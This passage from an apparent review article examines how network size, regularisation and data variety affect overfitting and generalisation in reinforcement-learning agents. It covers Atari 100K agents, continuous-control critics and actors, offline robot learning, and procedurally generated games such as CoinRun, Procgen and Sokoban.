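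Adding features increases the first term but may reduce I. Suppose a small model has 25 features and an error of 0.02, and a large model has 100 features and an error of 0.001.

| Episodes | Small model's regret | Large model's regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 7,900 + 10,000 = 17,900 | 31,600 + 1,000 = 32,600 |
| 1 million | 25,000 + 100,000 = 125,000 | 100,000 + 10,000 = 110,000 |
| 10 million | 79,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,079,000 | 316,000 + 100,000 = 416,000 |

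The small model does better until about 690,000 episodes, after which its fixed error outweighs the large model's slower learning. The large model has four times as many features, which doubles √d, so it can overtake the small model only if its error is less than half as large. If the large model's error were 0.01, it would never catch up.

Korkmaz's theorem generalises this. For a model with d features and any ε above zero, it constructs a smaller model with d^(1 − ε/2) features and a larger error. The smaller model has the better guarantee below d^(2 + ε) episodes, and the larger model does above d^(2 + 4ε). With d = 100 and ε = 1, the smaller model has 10 features, and the thresholds are a million and a trillion episodes.

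The mathematics makes the reversal plausible, but it provides little evidence about Atari. The guarantees are for the worst case, where each model faces the hardest environment in its own class. Korkmaz points out that all these environments share the same rules for moving between states, but their rewards can differ, so the theorem does not show a small model beating a large one at the same game. It also assumes features that are fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own. Zanette and colleagues' algorithm explores far more cleverly than most Atari agents do, and they have no efficient way to run it.

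The theorem's "low-data" range also requires a fairly large amount of data. Its lower bound applies only when the number of episodes exceeds roughly the square of the number of features. The final layer of a typical Atari network is a weighted sum of 512 learned features. Even if that layer were the whole model, the bound would start to apply at about 262,000 episodes, but Atari 100K allows only 100,000 individual actions.

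### Seven agents and what they predict

The argument therefore depends mostly on the experiments. Korkmaz compared seven agents, all variants of the deep Q-network, or DQN. A DQN takes the last few frames of the screen as input and estimates the future reward for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, so a single network serves as both critic and policy.

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) splits the last part of this network in two. One half estimates how good the current situation is, and the other estimates how much better or worse than average each action is. In a driving game with no cars ahead, steering left or right makes almost no difference, and the first half can learn that the situation is good without a separate estimate for each action. Every experience improves this shared estimate,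 which should help when experience is scarce.

C51 and IQN instead predict the whole distribution of future reward. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced C51, whose network outputs 51 probabilities for each action, one for each of 51 evenly spaced amounts of reward from −10 to 10. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 10 half the time and to nothing the other half. DQN would learn to predict 5, which never happens, while C51 can give 10 and 0 a probability of one half each. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced IQN, which takes a fraction as an extra input and returns the matching point in the distribution. Given 0.9, it predicts the amount that the future reward will fall below nine times in ten. Both agents normally still choose the action with the highest average predicted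 reward.

With 200 million frames, learning the distribution helps. Bellemare and colleagues reported a median of 1.78 and a mean of 7.01 for C51 over 57 games, compared with 1.51 and 3.73 for the dueling network. With 100,000 interactions, Korkmaz got these results:

| Agent | What it changes in DQN | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | Nothing | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
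| Double-Q | Corrects over-optimistic estimates | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | Revisits surprising experiences more often | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| Dueling | Separates situation from action | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | Predicts 51 probabilities | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | Predicts a fixed set of quantiles | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | Predicts any quantile | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

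The dueling network's median is more than twice that of C51 and more than four times that of IQN. The standard errors are below 0.01, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Its 20th percentile is also the highest, so it did better on the harder games too. C51 and Double-Q have slightly higher means, but the difference is about one standard error, so the three are effectively tied on that measure. Korkmaz is right that rankings at 200 million frames do not reliably hold at 100,000 interactions.

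The further claim, that the dueling network won because it has lower capacity, is much weaker. C51 is best compared with DQN, because it is a DQN with a different kind of output. If predicting a distribution took too much data, C51 should have done worse than DQN, but its median and mean are both about twice as high. Even IQN is slightly ahead of DQN on all three measures.

In the original designs, the dueling network is larger than C51, with about 3.3 million parameters to C51's 2.2 million for a game with 18 actions. Each of its two halves has a layer of 512 units, so Wang and colleagues had to give an ordinary network 1,024 units in that layer to match its parameter count. At equal size, and with 200 million frames, the dueling network beat the ordinary one in 43 of 57 games. Its advantage probably comes from how it arranges its parameters rather than from having fewer of them.

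Korkmaz's second theoretical argument deals with distributions directly. Learning the probabilities of k possible outcomes to within a total error of ε takes about k/ε² samples, and an error of ε can be enough to misrank two actions whose average rewards differ by ε. With 51 outcomes and an error of 0.1, that means about 5,100 samples, compared with roughly 100 for estimating an average alone. But such an error won't necessarily change the ranking, because C51 chooses actions by their averages, and a distribution learned from 100 samples can have quite the wrong shape and still have nearly the right average.

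Korkmaz gave all the agents the training settings of DrQ, an agent from *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) that trains on randomly altered screen images. This keeps the comparison uniform, but DrQ has a dueling network, so its settings may suit that design better than the others. Similarly, in the language-model experiments, using the same weight decay for every model was enough to hide the benefit of larger ones.

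DrQ's results also raise doubts about the numbers. Korkmaz criticises its developers for never comparing it with the plain dueling network underneath. They did plot the result for their agent without altered images, although that agent combined the dueling network with two other improvements. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists that agent's median as 0.058, rising to 0.268 with altered images. Korkmaz's dueling network scored 0.230 with the same settings but without the two other improvements. So two similar agents, implemented by different people, differ by 0.172, more than the 0.136 gap between the dueling network and C51. It isn't clear why, and until someone finds out, it is hard to rely much on explanations of the smaller gap.

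### Wider networks with periodic resets

Schwarzer and colleagues varied the size of the network. Their agent, BBF, has a 15-layer image network with every layer four times its standard width. It also makes eight updates for every interaction, each on a sample of its stored experience, while DQN makes one update for every four interactions. The number of updates per interaction, called the replay ratio, is much like the number of epochs in language model training, and raising it carries the same risk of overfitting.

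BBF limits overfitting mainly through periodic resets. Every 40,000 updates, it resets its final layers to random values and moves its image-processing layers halfway towards random values. It keeps its stored experience, so the network relearns the game from everything the agent has collected so far. Without resets, agents tend to overfit to their earliest experience, and critics in continuous control have a similar problem. BBF also uses a weight decay of 0.1 and is trained to predict its own internal representation of future frames.

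The most useful experiment on size compares BBF with its predecessor, SR-SPR, at several widths. SR-SPR has no weight decay and gentler resets, which move the image-processing layers only 20% of the way towards new random values. With two updates per interaction, SR-SPR did best at one to two times the standard width, and its score collapsed as the network grew further. BBF's score rose up to four times the standard width and was about the same at eight times. Larger networks had lower training error for both agents, but only BBF's game scores improved. Strong weight decay similarly helped Kim and colleagues' language models benefit from larger size.

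Parameter count was a poor guide to performance here too. Schwarzer and colleagues also widened the three-layer image network that DQN uses. At each width it has about 50% more parameters than the 15-layer network, yet it did worse with both agents.

They then removed parts of BBF one at a time. Removing the resets, the weight decay or the self-prediction exercise lowered the score. Weight decay mattered more at eight updates per interaction than at two, as expected if it works by limiting overfitting. With the larger network, it also became essential to take training targets from a slowly changing average of the network's past parameters, which had helped SR-SPR only somewhat. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by the replay ratio and the resets.

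These tests do not identify which ingredient makes extra width useful. BBF and SR-SPR differ in several ways at once, and removing a part from the finished agent shows what that part contributes at only one width. Testing whether wider networks need resets in particular would require varying the width with and without resets, keeping everything else the same.

BBF's interquartile mean was 1.045, compared with 0.631 for SR-SPR. Its median was 0.917, about four times that of Korkmaz's dueling network. Murphy lists the dueling design and the prediction of whole distributions among BBF's components. So an agent that predicts distributions can learn quickly, at least when the rest of its training suits that approach.

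BBF may be tailored to these 26 games. Korkmaz notes that the benchmark's creators chose games on which their own agent or an existing one, Rainbow, did well. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore also trained BBF on 29 other Atari games. These were considerably harder, but BBF's components generally helped even more on them. BBF also stayed ahead of SR-SPR when both had a million interactions instead of 100,000.

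### Five times wider, or five networks

Even with BBF's recipe, widening the network eventually stops helping. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, made BBF's already wide network five times wider and kept the other settings. They also trained an ensemble of five BBF networks of the original size, averaging the five estimates to choose actions and set training targets. To save compute, all the agents made two updates per interaction instead of eight.

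| Agent | Parameters | Interquartile mean | Training compute relative to BBF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF, five times wider | 210 million | 0.72 | 14 |
| Ensemble of five | 195 million | 0.96 | 8 |

The single wide network and the ensemble had almost the same number of parameters, but the wide network did worse than the original and the ensemble did better. Feigenbaum and colleagues think the wide network probably overfitted. That is plausible, but they did not retune its resets, weight decay or learning rate, and doing so might have improved its performance. The result therefore shows only that BBF's settings do not suit a network of that size.

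The evidence for the ensemble is also modest. It beat BBF in 15 of 26 games, with five runs per game, and the researchers built it with two of BBF's other features turned off. Still, the result agrees with the language-model experiments, where averaging a few models helped more than enlarging one. Each network in the ensemble has its own store of experience and its own priorities for replaying it, which should help keep the networks' errors different.

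Other recent work on the benchmark mostly compares methods rather than model sizes. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.93 for its own agent and 0.54 for an enhanced version of Rainbow, which also learns the distribution of reward. DreamerV3 scores 1.25 in the same comparison. It gets more out of the two hours of experience by learning a model of the game and training partly on imagined play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2, which searches ahead through possible moves at every step, the best agent on the benchmark.

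These averages are poor measures of how an agent does in its worst games. Schwarzer and colleagues describe BBF as superhuman because its interquartile mean is above 1, but it beat the human score in only 12 of the 26 games. It scored almost 13 times the human level in Breakout, about 3% of the human level in Seaquest, and barely more than a random player in Private Eye. It also did worse than the smaller SR-SPR in a few games, including Frostbite and Hero. BBF's interquartile mean would barely change if its scores in Seaquest and Private Eye fell to zero, because those runs are already in the lowest quarter, which the measure leaves out.

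## Control agents that learn from stored experience

An Atari agent presses one of a few buttons, while an agent that controls a robot chooses continuous quantities, such as the force at each joint. Most continuous-control agents have a policy network, often called the actor, separate from the critic, so researchers can resize one without changing the other. Some have found that larger critics are more accurate, and others that they stop working altogether.

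### How a critic's errors feed back

The agent records each step as a transition, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It keeps these transitions in a store called a replay buffer and trains the critic on random batches from it. For each transition, the critic's estimate for the state and action should match this target:

target = r + γ × Q̄(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would choose in s′. The discount factor, γ, is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Q̄ is a slightly outdated copy of the critic. The gap between the estimate and the target is the temporal-difference (TD) error.

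Suppose γ is 0.97 and the critic overrates by 10 points a lunge that the robot has never tried. The policy tends to choose highly rated actions, so a′ becomes the lunge, and the target for the step before is 9.7 points too high. Once the critic has learned that target, the error moves back another step. Thirty steps before the lunge, it is still about 4 points. Normally the robot will eventually try the lunge, fall over and record a low reward, which corrects the estimate.

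The data and the targets also keep changing. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a low error on old transitions may therefore not carry over to new ones. Changing targets can also make a network gradually worse at learning, a problem called plasticity loss. For a critic of fixed size, the paper reports that the best batch size and learning rate both fall as the replay ratio rises, meaning as the network makes more updates per transition.

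### Small critics and large batches

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) added critic size to this analysis. They trained agents on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid crawl or stand, with critics from 256 to 4,096 units wide. They also varied the batch size and, in their main runs, made one to eight updates per transition. For held-out data, they ran the same policy in a second copy of the environment and never trained on the resulting transitions.

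On the crawling task, wider critics had lower error on both the training and the held-out transitions. Larger batches lowered the training error at every width, but for critics 256 or 512 units wide, they left the held-out error flat or raised it. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. Unlike ordinary overfitting, it mainly affects small networks.

Their explanation is that a larger batch gives a less noisy update, which moves the critic more directly towards its targets, and that this helps only if the targets are good. A small critic has to reuse the same features for many different situations, so fitting one transition changes its estimates for others, including those used to compute the next targets. A larger critic can represent these situations separately.

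To test this, they trained a second, "passive" critic on the same transitions and targets as the main one, but never used its estimates to compute targets or guide the actor. When the main critic was small, the passive critic had a high held-out error whatever its width. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, a passive critic of 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets quite well. So a network 512 units wide can represent good estimates, but learns them less well when its own estimates are used to compute the targets. Kim and colleagues' distilled language model similarly had enough capacity for a result that ordinary training did not reach.

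The passive critic does not quite isolate the effect of the targets, though. The main critic also trains the actor, so a wider one changes the experience that the agent collects, and better data could account for part of the improvement. The held-out error compares the critic with targets that the critic helped to produce, so it measures consistency more than accuracy. For example, in a task with very rare rewards, a useless critic that predicted zero everywhere would have a tiny error.

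The agents' scores are therefore important evidence, and they mostly favoured larger critics too. Fu and colleagues fitted this formula for D, the number of transitions an agent needs to reach a given score:

D = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

N is the number of parameters, σ is the number of updates per transition, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Like the basic scaling law for language models, this formula cannot represent cases where a larger model does worse. But on one task, where a humanoid had to stand, critics 2,048 units wide did worse than critics 1,024 units wide when there were few updates per transition. Fu and colleagues also used data on 13 other tasks from an earlier study, which always used a batch size of 128, and larger models sometimes did worse there too.

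Using the same batch size for every model can put some at a disadvantage, much as a fixed weight decay did in the language-model experiments. The rule fitted to the crawling task gives a best batch size, at one update per transition, of about 135 for a model with a million parameters and 900 for one with ten million. However, batches 8 to 16 times too large raised the amount of data needed by only about 30%.

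The way they counted D is a bigger concern for safety. They recorded when an agent first reached a score, even if it later got worse. Their main agent also resets all its parameters every 2.5 million updates, and they removed the resulting drops in score from the analysis. Ignoring these declines is reasonable for measuring how fast an agent learns, but a real robot that kept learning while in use might fall over during each drop.

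### Large critics that stop working

Fu and colleagues used network designs that other researchers had developed to make large critics trainable. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much such designs matter in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took an agent whose critic has about 3 million parameters and multiplied the critic's width and depth by three and by five. The largest critic had 139 million parameters. The agent had to make a simulated dog and a simulated humanoid run.

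The design of the critic made little difference at the original size. At the larger sizes, most designs of ordinary critics, in which every connection is present and trained, performed much worse, and those without residual connections collapsed. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction, and information can pass through many layers without getting lost. Even with residual connections, ordinary critics did not benefit fully from their size.

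Removing connections through dynamic sparse training helped. The researchers deleted 60% of the connections at random before training, then repeatedly replaced the weakest remaining ones during training with new connections that seemed most useful based on the gradient. In the largest critics, this reduced the number of dormant neurons, which are units that have effectively stopped responding to any input. It also increased the number of independent features the critic used, but only in networks with residual connections.

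Even with 60% of its connections removed, a critic of 139 million parameters still has about 56 million, more than 18 times as many as the original critic, so the benefit did not come from making the critic small again. Ma and colleagues also tried sparse actors, but these worked best with a fixed set of connections, because changing the connections during training made the policy unstable. When they enlarged the whole agent to 362 million parameters, the original design failed completely. Residual connections prevented the collapse, and sparse training then improved the scores further.

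It isn't clear why size helped so reliably in one study and so rarely in the other. Depth may be harder to use than width, and Fu and colleagues changed only the width. But Ma and colleagues also widened two other agents with residual connections, without making them deeper, and ordinary training still gave worse scores. Size alone doesn't explain the difference either, because Fu and colleagues' models had up to about 200 million parameters. Fu and colleagues matched the batch size to the width, which may be part of the explanation, but neither study tested that.

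Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, restrict how a large critic can change rather than which connections it has. They freeze each large weight matrix W₀ at its random starting values and train only an added correction:

W = W₀ + B × A

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be.

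A small example shows why restricting a critic's rank might help. An agent moves left or right along a chain of 15 positions and gets a reward at the far end. The chain is simple enough to calculate the true value of every action, so the error measures a critic's accuracy and not just its consistency with its own targets. The ordinary critic has 82,176 trainable weights, while the rank-1 version has 1,088. The ordinary critic was the most accurate when Zhuang and colleagues trained the critics directly on the true values, but the rank-1 version was the most accurate when the critics had to learn from 500 stored transitions and their own targets.

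Across 13 simulated robot tasks and two training algorithms, low-rank critics did better overall than ordinary critics of the same size and sparse critics with about the same number of trainable parameters. Larger low-rank critics generally did better than smaller ones, so a large network worked well when its learning was tightly limited.

This counts against Fu and colleagues' explanation, because a rank-1 correction changes the estimates for many situations together, and they blame such shared changes for the poor targets of small critics. Sharing features may still cause the poor targets in their experiments, but it can't be harmful in every case. Held-out TD error also doesn't reliably identify the best critic. In a task with a humanoid robot on rough ground, the low-rank critic scored highest but did not have the lowest held-out error.

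### Small actors and cautious critics

After training, only the actor has to run on the robot. A small actor is faster and may be easier to inspect, which makes it attractive in safety-critical settings. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) kept the critic at its usual size and cut the actor to 32%, 5% and 1% of its usual number of weights. Scores fell as the actor shrank, and the critics showed more signs of overfitting.

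The main cause seems to be the data that small actors collect. When the researchers trained a full-sized actor on experience gathered by a smaller one, the smaller the collecting actor was, the lower the full-sized actor scored. Training the smallest actor on a full-sized actor's experience generally raised its score on the tasks where it had dropped most. This didn't always work, and in some tasks using only the larger actor's data lowered the score again.

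Small actors explored too little, partly because their critics' estimates were too low. The agent in these experiments, soft actor-critic, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to keep overestimates from feeding back into training, but this overcorrected when the actor was small. Using the average or the higher estimate instead raised scores considerably. On one task, controlling a hopping robot, small actors sometimes beat the standard full-sized agent. The effect was weaker for agents that learned from images.

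Regularising the critic, the obvious response to overfitting, helped much less. Mastikhina and colleagues tried weight decay, two kinds of normalisation and periodic resets, and most made little difference to the scores. Their measure of overfitting may have been misleading. They divided the critic's error on held-out data by its error on training data, but the held-out data came from a full-sized agent. A small actor's critic could have a high ratio because its actor had never reached those states.

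Higher estimates encourage the agent to try more things, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a physical robot. A developer could avoid some of that risk by training in simulation with a large critic and installing only the small actor on the robot.

### Limiting information instead of parameters

Another way to simplify a policy is to limit how much its actions depend on what it observes. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies*, introduced the Capacity-Limited Actor-Critic, or CLAC, which maximises

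reward − β × I(state; action)

The second term is the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much an observer can learn about the action from the state. It equals the overall variety of the agent's actions minus the randomness of its action in a given state. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

This "capacity" has little to do with parameter count. A billion-parameter network that always brakes has zero mutual information between state and action, because its action never depends on the state. Mutual information can be high in a one-parameter controller that pushes a pole back in proportion to its tilt. Malloy and colleagues built CLAC on an existing implementation of soft actor-critic and kept the same networks, so their comparison changes the objective while holding network size fixed.

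The penalty discourages an agent from acting differently in similar states for a tiny gain in reward, so it should make the agent less dependent on details of the training environment. In the first experiment, the agent moved along a chain of five states, each with a hidden best action. Every 50,000 steps, the researchers drew new best actions from the same distribution, whose average is about 0.29. CLAC did worse than soft actor-critic just after a change but then learned faster, apparently because it had learned to favour actions that were usually good. The researchers designed this environment to bring out the difference between the two methods, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a test.

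In a second, more realistic test, they trained agents to balance a double pendulum and to walk with a simulated four-legged "ant", then altered friction, mass, applied force and gravity. They chose β based on results in the unaltered environment. Both with changes of up to 5% and with changes of 5% to 10%, CLAC kept most of its performance, while soft actor-critic lost much more. CLAC's advantage was clearer for the ant. A version of CLAC whose penalty faded during training also did badly in the altered environments, which suggests that the limit must apply to the final policy as well as to early exploration.

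These are small changes to two simulated machines, and rare dangers pose a different problem. If a car can either cruise or brake, and a hazard is present in one step out of every thousand, a policy that brakes only for hazards has about 0.0079 nats more mutual information per step than one that never brakes, or 7.9 nats per hazard. Braking for hazards is therefore worthwhile only if each avoided crash is worth more than 7.9β in reward. The threshold is 3.3β for a hazard in one step out of ten, and 14.8β for one in a million. The penalty discourages responses to rarer events more strongly, but the threshold rises slowly enough that a reward reflecting the true harm of a crash would usually exceed it.

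### Diagnosing an agent trained on a fixed log

Sometimes an agent has to learn entirely from a log of past behaviour because letting a half-trained policy act would be too dangerous or expensive. If its critic, which estimates how good each action is, overrates an action, the agent can't correct the error by trying that action and seeing the result. Developers also can't compare a small model with a large one by running them.

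*A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to choose using only the training curves. It is mainly for conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the critic's training. The penalty lowers the critic's high estimates and raises its estimates for actions in the log, so the policy stays close to behaviour for which there is evidence.

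| Sign during training | Diagnosis | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average estimate for logged actions rises, then falls | Overfitting | Use the policy from the peak, or regularise the critic |
| The TD error or the penalty term stays high, but falls in a run with more capacity | Underfitting | Use a more expressive policy network, or keep the critic's features distinct |

The first sign appears because an overfitted critic can lower its estimates for nearly every action outside the log. Logged actions then look best, and the policy drifts towards copying the log, including its failures. Kumar and colleagues suggest regularising the critic with dropout, which switches off random units during training, or with an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the critic's internal features and limits what they can encode about the state.

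The second remedy involves more than enlarging the critic. Critics that learn from their own targets often end up with nearly identical features for different states, so a very large network may behave like a small one. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty on similarity between the features of successive states. In both cases, a conservative penalty of the wrong strength can produce the same signs as the wrong capacity. The conservative penalty is probably too strong if regularising the critic doesn't stop the fall in estimates, and too weak if extra capacity doesn't reduce the penalty term.

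In simulation, a robot arm learning to pick up and place one object showed the expected signs of overfitting with 50 or 100 recorded attempts, and of underfitting with 5,000 attempts spread over 10 or more kinds of object. In the second case, the temporal-difference (TD) error was between 1 and 2. Over a task of about 30 steps, that can add up to an error of 30 to 60, although the true values of any two policies could differ by at most 30.

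On real robots, the workflow revealed both underfitting and overfitting. Kumar and colleagues trained a Sawyer arm to put a lid on a pot and to open a drawer, using 100 recorded attempts at each. The standard policy failed all 12 trials of each task, and the curves indicated underfitting. When they increased the policy's image-processing layers from three to nine, it succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer.

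A WidowX arm learned to pick up and place an object from 200 recorded attempts, about 35% of them successful. This time the curves indicated overfitting. The policy from the recommended point in training succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, but the final policy succeeded in only 2 of 9. With an information bottleneck on the critic, the final policy succeeded in 7 of 9 trials and the best policy during training in 8 of 9. The robot with fewer recordings needed more capacity and this one needed less, the opposite of what the amount of data alone would have suggested.

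The workflow helps a developer pick the better of two policies, but it does not estimate how often that policy will fail. Even 8 successes in 9 trials are consistent with a true success rate from about 52% to nearly 100%.

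## Game agents trained on a limited number of levels

Games with computer-generated levels allow a stricter test than most of the Atari and robot-control experiments, because an agent can train on a fixed set of levels and then play levels it has never seen. Larger networks have mostly done better on this test, though most of the experiments record how often an agent succeeds but not how it fails.

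### Distinct levels as the scarce resource

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game for measuring how well agents generalise. The player starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The game generates each level from a number, so the researchers could control how many different levels an agent saw. They gave some agents between 100 and 16,000 levels and others an unlimited supply, but trained all of them for 256 million time steps. An agent with 500 levels spent about 500,000 steps on each, while an agent with an unlimited supply met about 2 million levels, mostly once each.

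They compared two image networks, the three-layer design from the original DQN and the 15-layer design that BBF later used on Atari. The table gives the percentage of unseen levels that each solved.

| Distinct training levels | Three-layer network | 15-layer network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 97.8 |
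| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the three-layer and 15-layer networks both solved over 99% of those levels and about two-thirds of new ones. With 500, the 15-layer network overfitted less. Its success rate was 19 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 27 points lower for the three-layer network. With an unlimited supply of levels, there was no fixed set to overfit to, but the three-layer network still solved only 90%, so its main problem was learning the game itself.

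The table is better evidence for depth than for size, because both networks have roughly 600,000 parameters in their usual forms with CoinRun's small images. A better test of size used an enlarged version of the 15-layer network, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained it on 500 levels, it did even better on new levels than the original 15-layer network. Networks larger than that brought diminishing returns.

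With 500 levels, regularisation through weight decay, dropout or randomly masking parts of the image also improved results on new levels. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these, perhaps because an agent that is often pushed off its route can't rely on having memorised it. The researchers ran these tests mainly on the 15-layer network and did not tune the regularisation separately for each network size. In the language-model experiments, comparing sizes without that tuning made large models look worse than they were, so the CoinRun results may underestimate the benefit of size.

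### Sixteen games and four networks

CoinRun is a single, fairly simple game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels, including a new version of CoinRun. Agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost all of the games, and in some they needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they trained on.

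In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised the agents' scores on the training levels. This is unusual, since a larger training set is normally harder to fit. The researchers attribute this to the easy levels in a varied set, where agents can learn skills they need to make any progress on the hard ones.

To test the effect of network size, they trained four networks on 500 levels of each game: the three-layer network and three versions of the 15-layer one, with one, two and four times the usual number of channels. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the parameters, so the widest 15-layer version had about 16 times as many as the narrowest. They lowered the learning rate as the width increased and found no obvious gains from tuning other settings. Wider networks did better on new levels, though the improvement was much larger in some games than in others.

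The wider networks also learned faster when the supply of levels was unlimited, so part of their advantage on new levels may come from learning the games better in general rather than from overfitting less. The three-layer network's poor results are even less informative about overfitting, because it learned almost nothing.

Another experiment casts some doubt on the Atari results. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, roughly as in an Atari game. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over. High Atari scores may similarly depend heavily on memorised sequences, whatever the size of the network.

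### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained two recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, to play it. The smaller network has one module and runs it once per move. The larger network has three modules and runs them all three times per move. The larger network has about 300,000 more parameters and needs about three times as much computation.

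The large network did better than the small one on new levels, whether they were trained on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels. With 10,000 training levels, the large network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for the small network.

Since agents collect their own experience, the large network might have done better because it found more useful data. Guez and colleagues checked this by training both networks to imitate an expert's moves, so that neither had to explore. With small datasets, the two networks had similar training errors, but the large one still did better on new levels. This is fairly strong evidence that the network itself was responsible for the better generalisation.

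It is less clear which property of the network mattered. A network with no more parameters than the small one, but which ran one module nine times per move, learned less well than the large network. A network with nine different modules, each run once, started more slowly than the large network but reached a similar final score. More parameters and repeated use of the same modules both seem to help, though these comparisons did not limit the number of levels.

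One possible explanation is that the large network learned a general way of planning that is useful on any level, while the small one relied more on patterns specific to its training levels. Letting trained networks of this type wait for up to ten steps before their first move raised their success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, as one would expect if they used the time to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the algorithm learned by a network of the same type also works on grids two to three times the area of the training grid.

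The large network also lost less performance when conditions changed slightly. All the training levels had four boxes. When Guez and colleagues tested the networks on levels with seven, performance fell by 3.5% for the large network and 18.5% for the small one.

### A case where the smaller network did better

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite result in a much simpler game. Their agent had to find a goal in a small grid of four rooms connected by doorways. They trained it on 40 starting situations, each with its own layout, goal, starting position and direction, and tested it on 40 new ones.

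The study was mainly about exploration. Agents that kept taking random actions for longer did about as well in training as the others, but better in new situations. They had seen more of each layout, including places off the efficient routes, where some of the tests started. An agent can therefore get more variety from the same 40 situations by exploring them more. Longer exploration also helped when the doorways were in new positions, which the agent could not have seen in training.

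The researchers repeated the test with a smaller network, which did better in new situations, in both familiar and new layouts. The result is an average over 100 runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the smaller network overfitted less.

Parameter count is again a poor measure of the change. The smaller network lacked two of the original's three hidden layers after the image-processing stage, but these held only about 5% of the original's parameters, judging by the dimensions given. The paper also lists a very weak weight decay of 0.00001, and stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap.

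This result can be reconciled with the others. A nine-by-nine grid takes little capacity to master, so extra layers could help little and could still do harm. The smallest network in Procgen, by contrast, could barely learn the games. The number of situations may matter too, since even in CoinRun the better network had no advantage with 100 levels.

### More tasks or more recordings

An agent that learns from recordings cannot explore, so its developers have to decide what to record. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) studied teams of such agents in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. One of their four environments is a simulated warehouse, where each task has its own shelf layout and number of robots. The others involve foraging, routing on a grid and small battles.

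They trained models on one task, then on more, and tested them on tasks that were not in the recordings. From one training task to the best larger set, performance on new tasks rose by a factor of 5.4 in the warehouse, 3.2 in the battles, 2.9 in routing and 1.3 in foraging, averaged over three training methods. In the warehouse, it rose even as performance on the training tasks declined. In foraging, though, one of the three methods got worse as tasks were added.

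Adding a task also adds recordings, so they ran a separate test in the warehouse that kept the tasks fixed and increased only the amount of recorded play. Performance on the training tasks improved, but more recordings of the same few warehouses taught the models little about others, and performance on new tasks soon levelled off.

Larger models helped more. The researchers kept the data fixed and tested models with 116,000 to 13 million parameters. Performance on new tasks improved consistently with size up to at least 6.2 million parameters. Earlier work on one of the same models had found that the narrowest setting was best when it trained on a single task, so the variety of the data may determine whether a larger model helps. However, the researchers scored the best version of each model saved during training, so their results would not show harm from overfitting later in a run.

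They also proved a bound on how far a model's reward on a new task can fall short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ ε + 2 × L × d

Here ε is the largest shortfall on any training task, and d is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, measured by how much their rewards and dynamics differ. L limits how much any policy's total reward can change per unit of distance. The factor of 2 appears because moving to the new task can lower the model's reward and also raise the best achievable reward, each by up to L × d.

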